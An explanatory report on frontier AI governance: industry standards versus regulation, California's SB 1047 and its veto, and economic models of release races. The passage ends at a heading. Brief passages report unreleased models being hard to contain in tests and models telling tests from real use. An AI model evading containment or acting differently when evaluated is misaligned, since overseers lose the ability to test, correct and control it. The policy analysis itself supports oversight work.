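# Industry standards or regulation for frontier AI, and the case for slowing releases

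## What is the difference between an industry standard and a regulation?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them have so far governed themselves mostly through industry standards, which are written practices that the companies or a standards body agree on and that no law requires anyone to follow. Legislatures have had mixed success in adding regulation, meaning binding rules that a public authority sets and enforces with legal penalties. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the best-known attempt, in September 2024, and more modest laws have followed.

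International trade law makes the same distinction. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines a standard as a document from a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory" (quoted in a handbook from the American National Standards Institute, ANSI, 2022). A regulation can contain the same text, but compliance with it is mandatory. According to a teaching unit from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), authorities can keep a product off the market if it fails a regulation, whereas a product that fails a standard may still be sold.

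### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, while older AI systems each did one job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading Western developers of these models, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek also build them. Few companies build leading models because the work is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

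Misuse is the most concrete danger. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The other main misuse concern is biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

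Loss of control, by contrast, needs no malicious user. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. But by November, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources described the companies' strongest internal models as difficult or even impossible to contain in tests.

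Frontier AI laws mostly don't cover everyday harms to users, such as fabricated information, fraud, and the increased loneliness seen in a small share of people who use AI companion apps. The American state bills that CSIS compared define catastrophic risk by thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a misled or distressed user has to turn to consumer protection law and the ordinary courts.

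### Training, internal deployment, release and use

A rule can apply at four points in the life of a model. The first is training, when developers process huge amounts of data on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, then refine the resulting model. Lawmakers usually decide which models to regulate at this stage by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. One proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would require a risk assessment before a frontier training run starts.

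The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses the model within the company, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Models used this way are often configured in riskier ways than anything a customer sees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use such systems to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

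Release, or deployment in the usual sense, makes the model available to people outside the company. The degree of access varies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and hosted access, in which customers use a model that stays on the provider's servers. A company can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. This choice affects how much control the provider has during the last stage, use. The provider can monitor, patch or switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall weights once they are public.

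A company can therefore slow its releases without slowing development. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than those they sell, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A company can also use such a model to help build the next one without releasing it to customers. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its models in private determines what it can release later, and when. Yet most obligations in current AI law take effect when a model is released. Nuclear and drug regulators start much earlier, with inspectors on site at reactors and access to trial protocols before testing begins.

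Some people think that delaying only the public release of a model makes matters worse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants a model to spend at least 90 days in public use before its maker may use it to build a successor. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model has even less justification for letting that model design its replacement. The opposing worry is that determined outsiders will eventually get a public model to help with a weapon, a risk that is lower for an internal model. Both sides can accept what an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

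Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances or reaches the public, without stopping it. A safety gate bars a model from training, internal use or release until it meets a set safety test. A speed limit imposes a waiting period or caps how much capability may grow in a given time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, makes speed limits one of five principles for legislation and proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve the next. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its own next model by at least six weeks. Both steps slow development, but neither necessarily delays the release of a finished model.

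### From company policy to licence

Several arrangements lie between a company's private rulebook and a state licence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, treats them as a continuum in its 2015 study *Industry Self-Regulation*. Four questions distinguish them.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule? | Who checks it? | What happens on a breach? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
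| Company policy | The company | The company, or an evaluator it invites | Criticism; legal trouble if public claims were deceptive | The company, by rewriting the policy |
| Joint commitment | Several companies, often with a government | The signatories, journalists, researchers | Loss of reputation, pressure from the other signatories | Any signatory; others never joined |
| Technical standard | A standards body with industry and outside experts | The company or a certifier | Loss of a certificate or of customers | Anyone, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
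| Co-regulation | Industry drafts, the state approves | An industry body, with the state behind it | Usually industry sanctions, then state action | Depends on whether the law makes membership compulsory |
| Statute | The legislature, often with an agency filling in detail | A regulator and the courts | Fines or court orders | No company within its scope, short of quitting the market |
| Licence | The legislature and a licensing agency | The agency, before the activity starts | Refusal, suspension or revocation | Nobody who wants to carry on the activity |

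The typical company policy is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A company that publicly promises to follow its framework makes a voluntary commitment, and breaking that commitment carries no legal penalty of its own. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, stresses that companies can withdraw at any time and for any reason. They may well do so because of commercial pressure from revenue, investors and rivals to release earlier and test less. General law still sets some limits. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can pursue deceptive claims about AI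 without any AI statute.

Companies make joint commitments in front of governments and each other. Leading companies made commitments to the White House in 2023, and twenty signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. But the companies still judge their own compliance. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates technical methods for governing AI models in use and finds three of them blocked under pure self-regulation, because each depends on a trusted outside verifier. The OECD study also raises the problem of free-riders, which stay out of the scheme, avoid its costs, and still benefit if it keeps the government from legislating.

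Technical standards are more detailed and come from a more formal process. It is hard to tell from a standard's text whether it is legally binding. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, the standards organisation ASTM took it over, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory in 2012. The nearest equivalent in AI is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which is still voluntary.

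Under co-regulation, the state openly endorses rules that industry has drafted, as it belatedly did with toys. The OECD's *Regulatory Alternatives*, an annex to an earlier report on regulatory policy, describes the usual form as a code of practice that companies write in consultation with government and that industry bodies enforce. This approach draws on industry's expertise, but the companies that write the code may use it to keep out competitors, or the regulator may become too close to the firms it oversees. Some schemes are much easier to leave than others. Some financial regulators make membership of an industry scheme a condition of the licence to operate, so a company cannot leave and stay in business.

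A statute can leave engineering decisions to the firm. The same annex distinguishes performance-based rules, which set a required result and let the firm choose the method, from process-based rules, which require the firm to find and reduce its own risks systematically. Process-based rules suit products with many sources of risk that testing the finished product would miss. Frontier models fit that description fairly well, since they have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In the United States, federal law can also displace state law (known as preemption), so a company that cannot opt out of a state statute may still hope that Congress will override it.

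Licensing reverses the burden of proof. A company must satisfy the agency before it acts, whereas under an ordinary statute it can act unless the regulator finds a violation. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. A third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a model or checks a company's safety practices, can take part in any of the six arrangements. Its influence depends on who appoints it and whether a bad result obliges anyone to act.

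### Liability: paying after the harm

Everything in the table concerns conduct before anyone gets hurt, whereas liability applies afterwards. An injured party sues, and if a court holds the company responsible, it orders the company to pay. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful without an official prescribing how.

The standard analysis comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that whether liability or regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation. Developers know their models far better than any agency does, and a liability system costs little until something goes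 wrong. But no company could pay for the harm from an engineered pandemic, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. The case for rules in advance is therefore strong for catastrophic harms, while liability can play a larger role for everyday ones. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed formally that neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator knows too little and the injurer may escape suit or be unable to pay.

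Voluntary standards can also affect these lawsuits. Wildeford explains that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do, so a widely shared practice can become the benchmark for reasonable care. A company that skips tests its rivals routinely run weakens its own defence. But if the whole industry tests too little, the benchmark is low.

### One model under three regimes

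Suppose a company has finished a model called Heron. Its testers find that Heron discovers software flaws much faster than the previous model, and they cannot rule out that it would help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Safeguards against the pathogen risk will take another month. A rival will launch next week, and management wants to release Heron on Tuesday.

If company policy is the only rule, management makes Tuesday's decision. The company's framework calls for the missing safeguards, and management can wait for them, release Heron without them, or amend the framework before Tuesday. It doesn't have to tell any official. The company may offer the government an early look or decline to, because a White House order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary early access. If Heron later contributes to a disaster, the victims can sue.

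A disclosure law would give the company the four duties that CSIS found in all the schemes it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and mitigate them. The company could still release Heron on Tuesday, because it wouldn't need anyone's permission. But it would have to publish how it handles such risks, and if it shipped without the safeguards, it would have to either admit the gap or make a false statement that carries a penalty. Employees, journalists and rivals could compare the document with the product. If something went wrong, the company would have to report it within 72 hours under New York's law or 15 days under California's. Verification is the weak point, since Kwon and Casper found no independent means of it in either law.

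If the law required a release licence, the company would have applied months earlier and submitted its test results, and the agency might have commissioned its own tests. On Tuesday the pathogen question is still open, so the company has no licence, and releasing Heron would be unlawful even if it never harmed anyone. The rival would have to wait under the same law. The agency now has a responsibility it doesn't have under either of the other regimes, because it could deprive people of a useful model by being too cautious or approve a dangerous one for release by misjudging the tests.

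None of the three, as described here, covers Heron's work inside the company. Heron may have been writing code for its successor since the week its training ended, and it can continue to do so on Tuesday with or without a licence.

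## What would California's SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

California's SB 1047 would have applied to Heron's work inside the company as well as to its release. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Michigan Public (2024) described it as a measure that would make companies liable for harm from their models and require a "kill switch". The text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is narrower on liability and also covers much else.

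### Which models and which harms

The bill's duties applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a computing cost the developer estimated to be more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also become responsible by fine-tuning (further training) someone else's covered model, but only if it used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. Wiener defended the dollar thresholds by saying they exempted most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

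The harms in question were equally large. "Critical harm" meant one of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a serious crime
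- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties", but later state laws do. California's SB 53 requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and New York's RAISE Act requires 100 or more. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, so a terrorist's use of a chatbot to book a flight would not have counted.

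### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, the bill would have required a developer to have protections against the model's theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as state intelligence services. The developer also needed a written safety and security protocol, similar to what companies now call a frontier safety framework. The protocol had to set out how the company would test for critical harm, when it would shut the model down, and how it would deal with the possibility that the model could help create another covered model. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. The company had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

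Before training a model, a developer would also have needed a "kill switch", meaning the ability to promptly halt training and stop every copy of the model under its control. Companies that publish model weights would therefore not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

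A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluating it. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill's central prohibition barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluating it, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. Using the model to write code for its successor would very probably have fallen under this prohibition, because the exemption covered only the training and evaluation of the model itself.

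SB 1047 would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but it would have let the company judge that risk without an agency's approval. Heron's makers would have decided whether the unresolved pathogen question amounted to such a risk. If they went ahead on Tuesday, they would have had 30 days to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The attorney general could have asked a court to intervene, but would first have had to learn of the problem.

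From 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the report. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for taking concerns to the state, including concerns about models below the size threshold and dangerous conduct that broke no law.

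If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and punitive damages. A company that neglected its protocol without causing such harm or threat would have faced a court order but not this fine. Harm alone would not have made a company liable under the bill, because the attorney general also had to show a violation.

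The bill would also have placed duties on cloud providers. Anyone running a cluster capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, enough to reach the training threshold in under 12 days at full theoretical speed, would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model and be able to shut down their work. CSIS points out that the later California and New York laws place duties only on developers.

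The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Its members would have come from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, along with experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and two more members chosen by the Senate's rules committee. None could have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. The board would have approved the regulations and guidance that the state's Government Operations Agency planned to issue on size thresholds, audits and the prevention of critical harm, but it would have had no power to license models.

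### The role of industry standards

The bill left nearly all the engineering details of these duties to the companies and to standards bodies. It named no test for biological risk and no acceptable score. It required "reasonable care" and listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken it: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

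The bill explicitly used other developers' practices as a benchmark, as Wildeford says courts already tend to do in negligence cases. If every other leading company had outside biologists probe a model before release and Heron's maker did not, the attorney general could use that difference as evidence of carelessness, even though no statute mentions outside biologists. One company's improvement would therefore raise the legal risk for companies that failed to match it. The bill made the four considerations "relevant but not conclusive" so that a court could still find the whole industry's practice inadequate.

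Breaking its own promises would also have counted against a company. This would have given companies a reason to write vague protocols, which are easy to follow. But such protocols would have been judged poor in quality, and the bill separately demanded requirements that a third party could check.

The bill relied on standards in other ways too. Developers would have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, its parent the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". Their annual review of the protocol would have had to account for changes in best practice. State rules for auditors would have had to be at least consistent with the two federal bodies' guidance. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener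 called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made.

SB 1047 would have written a good deal of self-regulation into law. Unlike co-regulation, it did not require the state to approve a company's safety protocol. But unlike the voluntary arrangements, it would have prevented a company from dropping its protocol when a rival launched first, and would have let someone with the power to sue read it.

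### The August amendments and the votes

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024 would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new state entity to oversee the development of these models, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024).

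Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it, asking for less enforcement before harm occurred and more emphasis on holding companies responsible afterwards. Wiener accepted much of this in August. The amendments dropped the division and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency and the board. They removed the threat of perjury charges and limited the large civil fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which protected small companies that adapt other people's models.

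The amendment with the widest effect replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk with a requirement to take "reasonable care". The original wording required a developer to have good grounds for confidence that its model was safe, whereas the new wording applied to the developer's conduct, which the bill measured partly against that of other developers. This made the bill easier to comply with and more dependent on what the rest of the industry did.

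The Senate passed the original bill 32 to 1, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by a smaller margin than before, 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house. The Senate vote would have been enough, but the Assembly vote was six short of the necessary 54.

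### Supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the techniques behind modern AI, supported the bill, as did a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies. In an open letter to Newsom, quoted on California Compute's advocacy page *SB 1047 veto*, they argued that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill.

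Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than any other leading developer but did not quite endorse it. After the amendments, it wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though some aspects remained "concerning or ambiguous to us" (quoted in West Hawaii Today). OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener. It argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California" (quoted in Linklaters' *A delicate balance*) and that the federal government should set rules on frontier safety. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

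Companies and researchers who publish model weights were concerned about how the bill treated modified copies. Its prohibition on release covered the risk from those copies, so before publishing a model, a developer would have had to consider that someone could download it and strip out its safeguards. Critics saw this as a threat to open research, while supporters saw it as a reason for the rule, because publication can't be undone and testing beforehand is therefore more important.

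With no federal law in place, SB 1047 would have become a de facto national standard (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). That prospect set off an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. Newsom gave substantive reasons for his veto that can be tested, and the lobbying does not prove that the objections to the bill were insincere.

### Is size a good proxy for danger?

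In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill based regulation on the cost and amount of computation behind a model rather than on the model's "actual risks".

Training computation is a practical threshold because a company knows it in advance, and several of the bill's duties began before there was a model to test. The threshold determined which developers had to investigate their models' risks, and the prohibition on release then depended on the risk they found. Newsom's contrast between size and actual risk leaves out that second step. His objection has merit if the threshold would have selected the wrong models for investigation, and two years later there is evidence that it would have.

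Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that many of the models used considerably fewer operations, and that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

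SB 1047 would not have covered those models, whatever they cost, because a newly trained model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds. Anthropic would have owed no protocol, assessment, audit or incident report for most of what it released in 2026, a gap the bill's drafters did not intend. It might still have owed them for its largest models. Kaplan's statement concerns only "most" models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in the same LessWrong discussion that Mythos and Fable, the biggest Claude models, may well have exceeded the compute threshold.

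The threshold became outdated because developers learned to do more with the same computation. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, which is roughly the improvement Nesov guesses Anthropic made in 2026. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024 would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2025 and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. To keep covering models of the same capability, the threshold would have to fall about tenfold every two years.

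Anthropic has proposed a cut of that size since June 2026, to a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, not only the size of single training runs.

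SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the computation threshold every year, taking account of technical developments and public comment. But the first update would not have taken effect until 1 January 2027, so the threshold would have stayed at 10<sup>26</sup> throughout 2026.

The second condition, the $100 million minimum cost, would have caused more lasting trouble. The agency could change the number of operations but had no power to lower the minimum, which was set by statute and rose with inflation. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's pairing of the two figures suggests, then 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $10 million. Lowering the computation threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would have covered few additional models, if any, because models between the two levels would have cost less than the minimum. Cheaper chips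 would have put them even further below it. The legislature would have had to amend the law for a lower computation threshold to have much effect.

A threshold based on a model's abilities might last longer, but it also has problems. One candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A legal threshold based on loss alone could therefore miss improvements in the abilities that worry regulators. Loss also can't be measured until training is under way, so it can't trigger duties that begin before training.

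### Newsom's other objections

Newsom also warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The Claude figures support only part of this. They show that a frontier model can be cheap to train by 2024 standards. But they concern general-purpose models from one of the largest developers, so they provide little evidence about whether the danger lies with small firms or with narrow tools, such as a program that designs proteins. A lower threshold, or a rule covering all of a large developer's models, would cover an efficient Claude model, but a protein-design program would need a rule based on what it can do.

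The objection is a weak reason for a veto. California Compute replies that no bill can anticipate every future risk, and that the sensible course was to pass this one and expand it later. Newsom also worried about innovation in his veto message, yet extending SB 1047 to small models would have imposed costs on the startups it was designed to spare. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which leaves the question of smaller developers for later. In it, the legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*.

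Newsom next objected that the bill did not distinguish between high-risk and low-risk environments and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right that the bill's duties applied to a model regardless of what customers did with it. Many harms depend on the setting. Errors that are trivial in film recommendations could kill people in a hospital, even at the same rate.

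Catastrophic misuse is different, because the attacker chooses the setting. The same model that summarises one customer's email can help another attack a power grid, and regulation cannot cover the second ability without also covering the first. The blogger thezvi argues similarly in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on the use of an unsafe system are hard to enforce on its users and harder still on the system itself, so he wants the safety work done during development. Developers would also have borne the cost of the bill's assessment per model, not per customer request. Newsom's objection is a good argument for additional rules on hospitals, banks and employers, but a weak one against examining a general-purpose model before release.

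Newsom's fourth objection was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". This was speculative in 2024, and even if a partial law did mislead people about how well they were protected, the veto left them with less protection. Wiener wrote after the veto that, with Congress inactive, companies building a powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

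Evidence from 2026 strengthens the objection. If SB 1047 had been in force, Californians might reasonably have believed that it covered the most capable models, when it would have missed many of Anthropic's. Something similar has already happened. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish says that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. But the fault lies in setting a threshold and failing to revise it. The veto did not correct that, since SB 53, which Newsom signed, had the same threshold.

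Newsom also objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He had identified a real weakness in the bill's 2024 thresholds, though the bill required annual revision and relied on the same institute for guidance. The fixed dollar minimum most clearly fell short of his standard, and he could have asked the legislature to fix it. Instead he appointed academics to study the risks, and they produced the expert report that preceded SB 53.

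Newsom and Wiener had always largely agreed on the need to act. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that by September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI systems, he had ordered his agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill.

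The recommendations followed in November. They call for standards set by the state, independent testing during training and deployment, and verified plans for shutting models down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They go further than the bill he vetoed in two ways. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have let each company specify when it would shut a model down. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to describe how they would handle a model that could help build another.

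## Does commercial pressure lead companies to release models too early?

The case for a law like SB 1047 depends partly on the claim that companies release models too early when nobody stops them. There is an economic reason to expect this. The first company to release gains customers, while most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people who neither built nor bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Economists call such harm an externality. A company that gets the full benefit of releasing early but bears only part of the risk will tend to test for less time than the public would want.

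Safety work also takes time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper on the race to build human-level AI, uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer loses by investing in safety testing. A company that makes this investment falls behind rivals that don't.

### Two firms sharing a market

Suppose that two firms share a market worth 100. If they release at the same time, each earns 50. If one releases alone, it earns 70 and leaves 30 for the other. Each firm can wait until it has finished testing or release early, and an early release carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs the firm 40 and outsiders 400. On average, then, an early release costs the firm 4 and outsiders 40. The firm's expected earnings depend on what its rival does:

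| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 50 | 30 |
| Firm releases early | 66 | 46 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 16 more by releasing early. The rival faces the same figures, so both release early and earn 46 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. The two releases together impose an expected loss of 80 on outsiders. Even a cautious manager has reason to release early, because waiting alone loses sales and does nothing to prevent the rival's accident.

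A fine of more than 16 for early release would reverse the choice if the firm were certain to be fined. With a fine of 17, the firm would earn 49 by releasing early and 50 by waiting if its rival waited, or 29 and 30 if its rival released early. A fine of 17 would work only if the regulator caught nearly every early release. If it caught only half, the fine would have to exceed 32.

Liability has to be much larger than a fine the firm is certain to pay, because the firm pays it only if an accident happens. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent, the added liability must exceed 160 for its expected cost to exceed 16. Making the firm pay for the outsiders' whole loss of 400 would be more than enough. But a firm with only 100 left after the accident would expect to pay just 10, so it would still release early, which is Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay. SB 1047's large fines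 would have worked more like liability, since they required harm or an imminent threat.

The advantage of releasing first is 20 in this example. If it were below 4, both firms would wait without any law, because the expected loss from an accident would exceed the gain. A firm would also wait if an accident cost it more than 200, which is twice the value of the whole market. Commercial pressure to release early is therefore strongest where early customers stay and where outsiders, rather than the firm, suffer most of the harm from an accident.

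### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

The best-known formal model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

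A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, which is little when μ is 10 and skill varies by ten points. When μ is 0.5, that one point can outweigh any difference in skill.

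The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

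In a second case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams expect to win and therefore avoid risk, while weak teams cut corners to catch up. In a third, every team knows every capability, and the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. If the gap between them is small, the leader takes almost no precautions. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

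| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Danger generally rises with the number of competitors and always falls as enmity between them decreases. But adding competitors can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (μ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, moving from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

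In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, a result that surprised them. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. Frontier companies are closer to full knowledge, because they can try one another's products on the day of release, though they can't test unreleased models.

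The model leaves out much of the commercial AI business. It has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months or weeks and the second-best company still has customers. It also has no regulator and no buyers who might leave a careless team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts all the firms in the model equally, while a real accident might mainly hurt the firm responsible or mainly hurt outsiders. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a fuller version could make information uncertain or let the race unfold gradually. Their teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking, so none has an accident because it misjudged its own AI.

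But the teams race even under the assumption that a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone else. A dangerous race can therefore occur without the externality in the two-firm example, though an externality makes it more likely.

### Newer models of the race

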